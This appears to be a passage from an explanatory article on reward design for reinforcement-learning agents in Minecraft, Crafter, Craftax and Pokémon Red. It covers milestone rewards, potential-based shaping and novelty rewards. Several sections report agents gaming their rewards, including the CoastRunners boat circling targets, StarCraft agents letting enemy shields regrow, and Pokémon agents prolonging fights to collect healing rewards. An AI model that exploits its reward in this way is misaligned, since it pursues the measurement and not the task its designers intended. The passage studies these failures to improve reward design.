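Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games. The agent learned to obtain only the four items that the early-game model could already make, worth at most 4 points in total. Baker and colleagues had to lower the learning rate for this run, because at the usual rate the agent didn't even learn to collect logs. The comparison therefore changes both the penalty and the learning rate, although they tried five learning rates and used the best. Their explanation, that the agent forgot skills it had not yet needed, fits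 the result, but they did not test it directly.

### A milestone that gets in the way of the next

Even with 15 rewarded items, thousands of actions can separate one reward from the next. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. Baker and colleagues also call their reward *deceptive* in places, meaning the quickest way to one milestone can make the next harder to reach.

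In their example, the agent has just placed a crafting table and made a wooden pickaxe. The next items it can earn points for are cobblestone, which lies underground, and a stone pickaxe, which requires both cobblestone and a crafting table. A sensible player takes a few seconds to pick up the table, digs down, and makes the stone pickaxe there. But the quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig immediately and leave the table behind. The agent then has cobblestone but no table nearby for making the stone pickaxe.

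An agent that has never made a stone pickaxe has no reason to carry the crafting table. If picking it up takes three seconds, or 60 actions, VPT's discount factor reduces the value of the cobblestone reward by about 6%. This small loss is the only effect of picking up the table that the agent can learn about so far. As the agent gets better at collecting cobblestone quickly, it has the table with it less often, so it has fewer chances to discover the stone pickaxe.

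Under these rewards, the best policy is to take the crafting table along. Doing so takes three seconds, but a stone pickaxe is worth a full point and leads to the iron items. The agent leaves the table behind because of the order in which it discovers things. In the stepping-stone example from Marklund and colleagues, by contrast, staying put did earn the most reward.

VPT's best agent eventually overcame the problem and learned to return to crafting tables it had placed earlier. A designer could also reward the agent for carrying a table, but that would require another judgement about what is useful, and a player with plenty of wood can make a new table.

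### DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4

VPT needed human play to reach its first milestones. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a curriculum that adapts to the agent's progress. DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, and trains its policy largely on sequences generated by that model.

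The reward is simpler than VPT's and has no tiers. The agent receives 1 point the first time it obtains each of 12 items in a run: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Gaining or losing health adds or subtracts a hundredth of a point. A second log earns nothing, but the agent still has a reason to collect more wood because later items require it.

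DreamerV3 rewards each of 12 milestones equally, so an agent that reaches the iron pickaxe in every run but never finds a diamond scores 11 out of 12. Under VPT's reward table, the same agent would score 24 of the 40 points available up to the diamond pickaxe. DreamerV3's total is therefore less informative about the final step.

Every DreamerV3 agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. This is a weaker measure than VPT's 20%, the share of individual runs that contained a diamond, because an agent can find one during training and still fail in most of its runs. DreamerV3 also had easier controls. It could craft an item with a single command, and blocks broke much faster than they do for an ordinary player, so its first log was far easier to get than it was for VPT's untrained agent, which failed to get one. Jeff Clune, one of the VPT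 researchers, nevertheless told Scientific American that the result was unquestionably a major step forward for the field.

DreamerV3 could manage with so few rewards partly because it learns from every step, including those that earn nothing. In tests across several tasks, the researchers stopped either the reward or the prediction of images from shaping the agent's internal model of the world. Performance depended mainly on the image prediction. An agent that walks around without earning any reward still learns what trees look like and what happens when it strikes one.

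Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds without playing the game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it learns a world model from recorded human play and then practises inside that model. It also learns from the recordings to recognise when a player has completed a task, such as mining a log or making a pickaxe, and it earns a reward for completing these tasks inside the model. The world model has a context of 192 frames, just under 10 seconds of play. With such a short context, an agent could hardly learn to find a diamond from a single reward 20 minutes away, so breaking the task into short pieces is probably essential.

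In the real game, Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe in just under a third of its runs and a diamond in under 1%. VPT's best agent did so in 80% and 20% of its runs, but it had 27 years of practice in the game itself. Dreamer 4 did substantially better than the version of VPT that also learned only from recordings, and it used a hundredth of the data. It also succeeded more often, and progressed faster, than agents that only imitated the recordings. This is good evidence that training on rewards can improve on human habits, even when the agent earns every reward in its imagination.

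### Achievements in Crafter

Crafter, like DreamerV3's scheme, rewards each milestone only once per run. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Crafter's 22 achievements as a tree up to eight levels deep, with the diamond at the deepest level. Some achievements involve eating, sleeping or fighting, so an agent can collect many points without getting closer to a diamond.

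By 2025, an agent trained partly inside a learned world model averaged 67% of the maximum score after a million steps. The PPO agents of 2021 averaged 19%, and human experts averaged 65%.

Plain PPO reaches about 90% with far more training, but the last few points are much harder to gain. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined a PPO agent after 10 billion steps of training. In a typical run, the agent unlocked almost every achievement but struggled to eat a plant and collect a diamond. It collected a diamond in 35% of 10,000 new runs. Both achievements come at the end of a chain of steps, and eating a plant also involves a delay, because the agent has to plant a sapling and protect it until it ripens.

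The way the points are divided may be part of the reason. A diamond is worth 1 point out of 22, so missing it in 65% of runs lowers the agent's average return by about 3% of the maximum. Half of its runs lasted 632 steps or fewer, and only five reached the game's limit of 10,000. Nearly all the others must have ended in death. An agent that has already unlocked most achievements has little left to earn by staying alive. The researchers did not test whether a larger reward for the diamond would change this.

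*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) trained an agent to pursue any one of many goals on request, such as holding three pieces of coal. After a billion steps, it made a wooden pickaxe in every test and a stone pickaxe in 91%, but never an iron one. It could gather each of the basic materials, including three pieces of coal 86% of the time, but an iron pickaxe requires several materials at once, beside both a table and a furnace. An agent that can reach each milestone separately may still be unable to combine them.

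### From 18% to 71% in Craftax

Craftax, the nine-floor successor, remained difficult for much longer. In November 2025, *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) called it unsolved and reported that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward. In February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reported that no trained algorithm was known to have got beyond the first four floors.

*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes an agent that went much further. Its return was 162, or 71% of the maximum. It made armour, learned to cast fireballs and fought its way down to level 6, the fire realm. (The surface is level 0 and the final boss is on level 8.) The 18% was an average over many runs, while the 71% accompanies a recording of the agent at play, so the two may not be strictly comparable, but the improvement is much too large to dismiss.

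Cornelisse used PPO, a standard algorithm that had reached only modest scores before, with no human data and no prior knowledge of the game. The network had 14 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models, and trained for 20 billion steps. It included an LSTM, a type of network that carries information forward from one step to the next. This memory is probably useful in Craftax. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the player sees only 9 by 11 cells on floors that measure 48 by 48, so an agent without memory forgets a ladder as soon as it walks away from it.

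Cornelisse explains the game's difficulty in terms of *reachability*, or how likely an agent is to unlock a new achievement by chance given what it can already do. To measure the starting point, Cornelisse ran an untrained network through 1,000 games of up to 10,000 steps each. The network often woke up from sleep, placed a plant or made a wooden pickaxe. It placed a stone in about 1% of games and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. It never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements Cornelisse counts.

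A 0.4% chance is enough for PPO when thousands of copies of the game run at once. The other 53 achievements become reachable only as the agent learns. An agent that reliably collects wood has more chances to make tools, and one with good tools survives longer in the dungeon. Whether the agent learns a milestone therefore depends on how often it reaches that milestone after learning the previous ones, and rarity under random play can be a poor guide to this. VPT's early-game model similarly got further by doing familiar things more often.

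It is harder to tell which change caused the jump. A new reward scheme is unlikely, because Cornelisse's maximum is consistent with the graded rewards that Matthews and colleagues introduced. The long training and the memory are both plausible causes, but agents with more modest results had also used PPO with memory. This suggests that much of the difference came from the amount of training or the details of the method.

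### Splitting the goal without training an agent

Milestones also helped when AI systems wrote a program to play Craftax instead of training a network. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026), researchers had coding agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, repeatedly rewrite and test the program. Its average return levelled off at around 80, about half that of Cornelisse's agent. Only 0.2% of games reached the last floor, even when the researchers told the coding agents to maximise that percentage.

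The researchers then changed the coding agents' target from the share of games that reached the last floor to the chance of reaching each floor from the one above. Multiplying these chances gives the chance of reaching the last floor. The researchers found that this worked best of the strategies they tried, and in the next round they aimed for about 50% of games to reach the last floor.

Improvement is easier to detect on a single floor than in the overall success rate. With eight descents, an overall rate of 0.2% corresponds to an average chance of about 46% per floor, and a rate of 50% would require about 92%. At 0.2%, about two games in a test of 1,000 reach the bottom. If a change to the program improves the rate by half, the expected number rises to three, too small a difference to distinguish from luck. An improvement from 46% to 55% on a single floor is easy to detect in the same number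 of games, if enough of them reach that floor.

However, optimising one floor at a time carries the same risk as VPT's cobblestone reward. A program that rushes down the first ladder will reach the second floor more often, but it may arrive without the armour or food it needs for the third. Success on each floor depends on the state in which the player arrives, so improving results on one floor can worsen them on later floors.

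## When an added reward changes the goal

Milestone rewards are *shaping rewards*, which a designer adds to the task's own reward to guide learning. An agent that can earn such a reward repeatedly may never pursue the task itself, as in the stepping-stone example from Marklund and colleagues.

### A small reward that repeats

Suppose a game contains a pickup worth 1 point that reappears every 20 steps, and a final goal worth 100 points that ends the game. With a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that stays by the pickup and collects it for ever has a return of

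$$1 + 0.999^{20} + 0.999^{40} + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.999^{20}} \approx 50$$

If the goal is 500 steps away, it is worth 100 × 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61, and the agent does better by going there. At 1,000 steps, the goal is worth about 37, and the agent does better by continuing to collect. The two options are equally good when the goal is about 680 steps away.

Making the agent more far-sighted does not necessarily help. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the endless pickups are worth about 500. The goal is worth at most 100, so the best policy is to keep looping, however close the goal is. With a discount factor of 0.99, the pickups are worth only about 5.5, and the agent should leave for any goal within about 290 steps.

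A learning agent may loop even when the goal is close enough to be the better choice, because it usually finds the pickup long before the goal. Until it finds the goal, it has no reason to expect anything better. A time limit makes the loop less valuable, but the agent may still collect pickups until it has just enough time left to reach the goal.

### Loops in a bicycle ride, a boat race and a battle

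The best-known examples of such loops come from outside open-world games, but they are useful here because the games are simple enough that we can see which reward caused the loop.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

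Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short line of places leading to a goal worth 100 points. The agent loses 1 point per step, and the designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, it can earn more by repeating this than by reaching the goal.

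OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the score also rises when a boat hits targets along the course, and the targets reappear. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle through three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

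A third loop appeared in a benchmark based on the game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded a team of agents for removing health or shield points from enemies, some of which have shields that grow back when nobody attacks them for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents let these enemies recover instead of killing them, then damaged the shields again. He gives no figures for how often this happened, but *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, confirms that a team's total reward can exceed the nominal maximum of 20 because health and shields regenerate.

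### Shaping rewards that cancel

The bicycle and StarCraft rewards share a flaw, which is that they add reward when the agent makes progress but subtract nothing when it loses that progress. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a shaping reward with the right deduction leaves the best policy unchanged.

The designer first gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. On a bicycle ride, the potential might be higher the closer the rider is to the goal. When the agent moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, the shaping reward is the discounted potential of the new situation minus the potential of the old one:

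$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this works, add up the shaping rewards along a path, discounting each one as usual. The first three steps give

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big]$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these cancel. The terms in $\Phi(s_2)$ cancel in the same way. Only the two ends of the path remain, and after $T$ steps the total is

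$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term shrinks to zero if the game never ends, the discount factor is below 1, and the potential is bounded. The shaping rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ on every path. This sum depends only on where the agent starts, so it shifts every policy's return equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line still add 3 points for a step forward, but they also take away 3 points for a step back. The agent now loses 2 points by going forward and back, as it did before the designer added any reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps in a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. But the agent can't increase its total return by repeating the loop.

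Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form can change the best policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. Such rewards need not do harm, though. The milestone rewards for VPT and DreamerV3 lack this form because the agent never has to give the points back, yet both agents learned to obtain diamonds.

By the theorem, adding a potential also preserves the best policy when the task reward is a bad one. In CoastRunners, OpenAI used the game's whole score as its reward, so the targets were part of the task reward, although DeepMind (2020) describes them as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. Adding a potential to that score would have left circling in the lagoon just as attractive.

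### What happens when a run ends

Most training runs do end, and then the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ matters. Suppose a goal is worth 10, the spot beside it has a potential of 20, the start and the goal have a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. An agent that reaches the goal earns 10 because its shaping rewards cancel, but one that waits beside the goal until time runs out earns 20, so the added reward makes waiting the best policy.

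The usual solution is to treat the potential as zero at the end of every run, so that the last step subtracts whatever potential the agent still has. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this must include runs cut off by a time limit. This condition is easy to miss because the game itself has not ended and the agent may be somewhere with a high potential.

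*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of this solution in a task with a reward only at the goal. Once the final potential is zero, every run that misses the goal has the same return, whether the agent got within one step of it or never moved. The agent can still learn from the individual steps, but a method that compares only the totals of whole runs does not benefit from the shaping.

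### Why the theorem says nothing about speed

An agent can have the right best policy and still take far too long to find it. The prediction error shows what a potential does to learning. With the shaping reward included, it is

$$\delta = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

which can be rearranged as

$$\delta = r + \gamma\big[V(s') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[V(s) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

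This is the ordinary prediction error of an agent whose value function started out higher by $\Phi$. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for each action in each situation, and extended it to related methods. A potential is therefore a first guess at the value function. A good guess saves the agent work, while a bad one gives it something to unlearn. (Bahrpeyma cautions that the exact equivalence holds for estimates stored in a table and may not hold for neural networks.)

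Reward shaping can fail even when the potential is a perfect estimate of each state's value. Müller and Kudenko used the true value function as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. With this potential, the best action in any cell has a shaped reward of 0, and every other action has a negative one. The agent learned quickly when all its estimates started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

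The agent compares actions it has tried with those it hasn't. If its estimates start at 1, even the best action looks worse than the untried ones, so the agent keeps trying alternatives. If they start at −1, a mediocre action looks better than the untried ones, so the agent sticks with it. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a suitable constant to the potential can compensate for unsuitable starting estimates, but it can also bias the agent toward or against ending a run.

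A designer who knew the true value function would not need to train the agent, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. Klassen describes one of their tests, in which an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential depends on how many of these five stages remain, and collecting a flag raises it by a fifth of the estimated length of the task. This is a milestone reward in potential form. It requires only a rough estimate of the task's length, but the stages must have a known order, which many aims in an open-world game do not have.

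### Four rewards in Pokémon Red

Agents usually need several shaping rewards at once to learn a long game. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents to play roughly the first fifth of the game. Their standard agent starts with Squirtle, a water creature with an advantage over the first gym leader's rock creatures. Each run starts with a limit of 10,240 steps, and every completed event adds 2,048 more.

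| Reward | What earns it | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 2 points for each trainer battle, step in the story or similar event | Progress through the story, though agents often skipped the second badge |
| Navigation | 0.005 points for each map position the agent has not yet visited in that run | Exploration beyond the starting town |
| Healing | 2.5 points times the fraction of health restored, added up over the party | Visits to healing centres, and in some cases endless fights |
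| Level | 0.5 points per level up to a party total of 22, then 0.125 | Larger parties, but no clear gain in progress |

Pleines and colleagues then removed or enlarged individual rewards and tried other starting creatures, training each version five times.

| Version | Beat the first gym leader | Reached the second gym's city | Beat the second gym leader | Heals per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99% | 85% | 27% | 13 |
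| No navigation reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Navigation reward ten times larger | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| No healing reward | 99% | 91% | 7% | 1 |
| No level reward | 95% | 79% | 31% | 12 |
| Starting with Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% | 0% | 399 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 0% | 9 |

Agents needed the navigation reward to explore, but they explored less when it was too large. Without it, they visited an average of 35 positions and made no progress. At the standard size, 400 new positions earned as much as one event. When the reward was ten times larger, 40 new positions earned as much as one event, and agents avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking. Yet they visited only 3,284 positions, compared with 4,275 for the standard agent, probably because agents that avoid battles can't get past the trainers who block the way and don't earn the extra steps that events add to their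 budget.

The healing reward has the same flaw as the bicycle reward. It rewards agents for gaining health but doesn't penalise them for losing it. Agents that started with Bulbasaur, which has a move that drains health from its opponent, learned to fight wild Zubats, which drain health back. As a result, the fights hardly ever ended and Bulbasaur kept healing. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a healing centre for another reward. Some agents with other starting creatures fought near their home town and had the player's mother heal their creatures.

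This behaviour is unsurprising given the numbers. Restoring one creature from almost no health to full health earns about 2.5 points, more than the 2 points for a gym badge. Pleines and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.997, so an event 1,000 steps away is worth only 0.1 points. If a fight restored 5% of Bulbasaur's health every 20 steps, continuing the fight for ever would be worth about 2.1 points, slightly more than an event the agent could complete immediately.

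Removing the level reward gave the best overall progress of any version, but the results varied too much between training runs to show that the level reward did harm. The agent's strongest creature reached about the same level either way. Pleines and colleagues suggest that agents without the level reward concentrated on events, most of which are battles that raise levels anyway. These agents also kept smaller parties, averaging 1.6 creatures instead of 3.5. Catching a creature adds its levels to the party total at once, so the level reward probably encouraged agents to collect them.

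In another version, the agent chose its own starting creature, and it consistently picked Charmander, a poor choice against the first gym leader. Pleines and colleagues attribute this to timing. Choosing any of the three creatures immediately earns event and level rewards, and Charmander is the closest, one action nearer than Squirtle. Each step of delay reduces the reward by 0.3%, which here is at least 0.006 points. The first badge is more than 3,000 steps away, so its 2 points are worth only about 0.0002 when the agent chooses. The agent therefore loses more by taking one extra step than it could gain from a better chance at the badge. The researchers did not test this by swapping the creatures' positions, but the arithmetic fits their explanation well.

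### What each remedy costs

Giving a reward only once per run is the simplest way to prevent a loop. The event and navigation rewards both work like this, and neither led agents to repeat the same action. But a once-only reward can still distract the agent if it is too large, as the enlarged navigation reward did. It also works poorly for actions an agent should repeat. A player needs to heal many times on the way to the second gym, and a reward for the first visit to a healing centre doesn't directly encourage going back.

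A cap rewards repetition only up to a limit, as VPT does for logs and planks. The lower rate for levels above 22 is similar, but it only weakens the reward. In the pickup example, limiting the agent to 20 rewarded pickups reduces the value of the loop from 50 to about 17. The agent would then leave for the goal even if the goal were 1,000 steps away, but it might first spend 380 steps collecting all 20. The designer also has to guess a cap high enough to guide the agent for as long as it needs help, but low enough to prevent a long detour.

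A potential removes the incentive to loop, without the designer having to limit repetition. For the healing reward, the designer could make the potential proportional to the party's total health, so that losing health subtracts about as many points as regaining it adds. Pleines and colleagues did not try this. The change would remove the incentive for the endless Zubat fights, but the agent would also lose points whenever it took damage in battle. The best policy would be the same as without a healing reward, yet an agent that had not learned to win might start avoiding the battles it needs for progress.

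Removing a reward also removes the behaviour agents learned from it. Without the healing reward, Squirtle agents almost stopped visiting healing centres, and far fewer beat the second gym leader. After a defeat, the game returns the player to the last healing centre visited, so agents that never used one had to walk back from their home town. With Bulbasaur, where the loop had completely taken over the agents' behaviour, removing the reward was clearly worthwhile.

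The StarCraft reward would be even harder to give up. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, tested QMIX, a standard algorithm for training teams, on four StarCraft maps. With dense rewards it won 95%, 70%, 6% and 0% of battles. With sparse rewards it won no battles on any map. The researchers also had a coding agent read the game's source code and write programs to play the same battles. These programs won at least 85% of battles on every map with dense rewards. With sparse rewards they won every battle on three maps and 56% on the fourth. Removing a shaping reward therefore does much less harm to a system that does not have to find success by trial and error.

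A designer can also phase out the added reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that shrinks the shaping reward during training, so that the agent eventually learns from the task's reward alone. This should work well if the agent has already reached the goal by then, but an agent that has spent its training in a loop may have no experience of reaching it.

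Some designers keep the added reward and penalise the loops it causes. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) found that their Pokémon Red agents paced between two tiles to collect a small reward for moving. After they added penalties for revisiting the same tile and repeating the same actions, the share of runs with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. This evidence is limited because they identified loops by counting the same kinds of repetition that they penalised. They did not report whether the penalties made agents more successful at the game. Large penalties made training collapse, so they reduced the penalties about tenfold.

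None of the versions that Pleines and colleagues tried reached the third gym, which is behind a tree that the player has to cut down. The player must get the right item, teach a suitable creature the cutting move and select the move from a menu, and nothing earlier in the game requires any of this. The researchers think agents would need another reward to learn it, but warn that each added reward could create a new loophole. They suggest replacing the simple navigation reward with one based on curiosity, which might be less sensitive to the exact number of points.

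## Rewards for novelty and rewards from AI models

The curiosity reward that Pleines and colleagues suggest for Pokémon Red is an *intrinsic reward*, meaning one that the learning system computes for itself, so the designer does not have to decide what each step of a game is worth. Some intrinsic rewards encourage the agent to find something new, while others reward it for events that a language model rates as promising.

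### Counting visits and measuring surprise

A simple novelty reward depends on how often the agent has already been in a situation. If $N(s)$ is the number of visits to situation $s$, including the current one, a common bonus is

$$r_{\text{count}}(s) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $c$ sets the size of the bonus. With $c$ at 1, the first visit earns 1 point, the fourth earns half a point and the hundredth a tenth. An agent that stays in one place for 10,000 steps earns about 199 points in total, while one that visits 10,000 different places earns 10,000. The bonus therefore fades when the agent repeats itself, unlike a pickup that keeps reappearing at full value.

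Counting doesn't work well when situations rarely repeat exactly. In Minecraft, a slight turn of the head changes the whole picture, so nearly every count is 1 and nearly every step earns the full bonus. A designer can count something coarser, such as map positions, or use a method that treats pictures similar to earlier ones as familiar.

*Random network distillation* (RND) is a popular method of this second kind. It uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each picture into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers, using the pictures the agent has seen. The reward is the second network's error:

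$$r_{\text{RND}}(s) = \lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the fixed network and $\hat{f}$ is the one that learns. The error is small in a familiar room because $\hat{f}$ has trained on many similar images. It is larger in a new cave, so the agent earns more reward there.

Novelty alone is a weak guide to playing well. Hafner trained RND and another exploration method in Crafter with no reward from the game, running each ten times for a million steps. The agents learned some meaningful behaviour but did much worse than agents that received Crafter's own reward. NetHack is harder still, and *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can explore the whole game in a reasonable time, and that an agent seeking novelty has to rediscover facts that a language model may already contain.

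### The agent that watched the flowers

A novelty reward also depends on what counts as new. Peter Whidden, a programmer who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, first rewarded it for unfamiliar screens. In Whidden's account, as given by Dharna and colleagues, the program kept a collection of shrunken screen images and compared each screen the agent reached with them. If it found no close match, it rewarded the agent and added the screen to the collection.

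The novelty reward worked well at first, and the agent quickly left its starting room and went outdoors. It then stayed in one part of the starting town that had animated flowers, moving water and people walking about. These combined in so many ways that the agent kept seeing "new" screens without going anywhere.

If three people can each stand in any of 20 places, they can produce roughly 8,000 arrangements, before counting the flowers or the water. An agent that stands still might collect a reward for each arrangement that differs enough from the stored screens. Walking to the next town also produces new screens, but the agent first has to learn the way there.

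Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The animations no longer earned rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. If the threshold is too high, however, two different places with similar scenery will count as the same. Pleines and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding new map positions, which do not change when a flower moves.

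Dharna and colleagues call this an example of the *noisy TV problem*, in which an agent seeking novelty gets stuck watching something that never stops changing. They attribute it to the combination of the reward, the animations and the agent's use of raw pixels as input. An agent that received only a list of nearby objects would have earned nothing for a moving petal, though it might find another source of endless variety in the list.

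Whidden's later agent got further. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, it learned to build a team and beat the first gym leader, but after 50,000 hours of play it could not get through the cave on the way to the second. It also kept buying Magikarp, a notoriously weak creature.

The effect of a navigation reward also depends on the length of a run. The tenfold navigation reward that held back Pleines and colleagues' agents worked better for Whidden, whose runs always lasted 81,920 steps instead of getting longer with each completed event. When Pleines and colleagues switched to this fixed length, their agent reached the second gym's city, though it still avoided battles and menus.

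### People and agents exploring Crafter

People explore new games quickly, even when nobody gives them a goal. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares people with agents to see which intrinsic rewards most closely match human behaviour. The researchers analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 in a slightly simplified version of Crafter. A short video explained the buttons, and the players had up to 20 minutes, with no goal and no visible score.

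The researchers also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps, with 13 runs of each. The first received points for achievements and health, as in ordinary Crafter. The second, NovelD, earned a large reward when it crossed from familiar into unfamiliar territory, which it detected using RND. The third, APT, earned a reward for experiencing a wide variety of situations. A fourth agent acted at random.

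The researchers measured exploration by how many achievements each player unlocked, how far the player got through the tree of achievements, and how much of the map the player visited. Adults outperformed both novelty-seeking agents on every measure. The agent rewarded for achievements also beat the novelty-seeking agents on most measures. It roughly matched the adults on the average number of achievements per run, where it had an advantage because that measure is the closest to its own reward.

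The agents also needed over 100 times as many steps as people to perform similarly. Much of this gap probably comes from people's prior experience. About 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, and everyone knew that trees provide wood, whereas the agents had to learn such things from scratch.

Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities for each player that researchers often use as intrinsic rewards.

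| Quantity | When it is high | Link with people's achievement scores |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | The player spends time in many different situations | Positive |
| Information gain | The player tries actions that are new in their situation | No significant link |
| Empowerment | The player's choice of action strongly affects what happens next | Positive |

*Empowerment*, the least familiar of the three, measures how many different results a player can reliably produce. It is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, if eight actions reliably lead to eight different results, and zero if every action has the same result. A player standing beside a table with plenty of wood therefore has more empowerment than one standing in an empty field. The researchers calculated empowerment from the results each player had experienced and added it up over all situations.

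Information gain may have been a poor guide because most actions in Crafter usually do nothing. A player can gain a lot of such information by pressing every button in front of every object, without making any progress.

Entropy rose quickly at the start and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an agent might benefit from a reward for variety early on and a reward for control later. They did not test this idea by training an agent.

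The correlations are weaker evidence about human motives than they first appear. The researchers defined a situation by what the player was facing and carrying, and any recent gain in health, food, water or energy. Making a tool changes what the player is carrying, so many achievements automatically add a new situation to the player's total. People may have been seeking variety and control, or may have got both as a by-product of making tools.

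The agents' results also suggest that variety can be a by-product of pursuing other rewards. APT was rewarded for variety but had lower entropy than the NovelD agent and the agent rewarded for achievements. This may be because APT measured variety in its own abstract description of the game, which may differ from the one the researchers used. Another possible reason is that an agent needs to survive and make tools before it can reach many different situations, and the achievement reward taught those skills directly.

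The researchers also transcribed what people said to themselves while playing. Among the ten children who spoke often enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often, such as wanting to get some stone, also unlocked more achievements per run. The correlation was strong (0.8) but rests on very few children. The researchers found no such link for questions, or for adults. Stating goals may help children stay focused, but children who already understand the game also have more goals to state.

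### How Motif gets a reward from a language model

Someone who knows games understands that opening a door is usually progress and bumping into a wall is not. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) uses a language model to turn this kind of common sense into a reward for NetHack. The language model only compares short messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens," and never plays the game itself.

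To get messages to compare, the researchers first trained an ordinary agent to maximise NetHack's score and recorded games throughout its training. They took 500,000 pairs of game screens from these recordings and gave the messages in each pair to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They asked it to explain what the messages meant and choose the one that suggested better play, or neither. The standard prompt mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as ways to increase the score.

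An agent needs a number for each message, while the language model had only made comparisons. The researchers therefore trained a smaller neural network, the *reward model*, to give each message $m$ a value $r(m)$. The values predict the language model's choices through the formula

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

If the door message has a value of 2 and a message about bumping into something has a value of 0, the formula predicts that the language model will choose the door message 88% of the time. Training adjusts the values until the predictions fit its choices as well as possible. When the language model chose neither message, training pushes their values closer together.

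The agent does not receive these values directly. Motif first sets the lower half of them to zero, because the language model's judgements are noisy and small differences may mean little. It then divides each remaining value by a power of the number of times the message has appeared in the current run:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)/N(m)^{3} & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

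The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median value. The agent receives a message's full value the first time it appears, an eighth of it the second time and a twenty-seventh the third. However often the message appears, the undiscounted total never exceeds about 1.2 times the first reward, so an agent gains very little by repeatedly opening and closing the same door.

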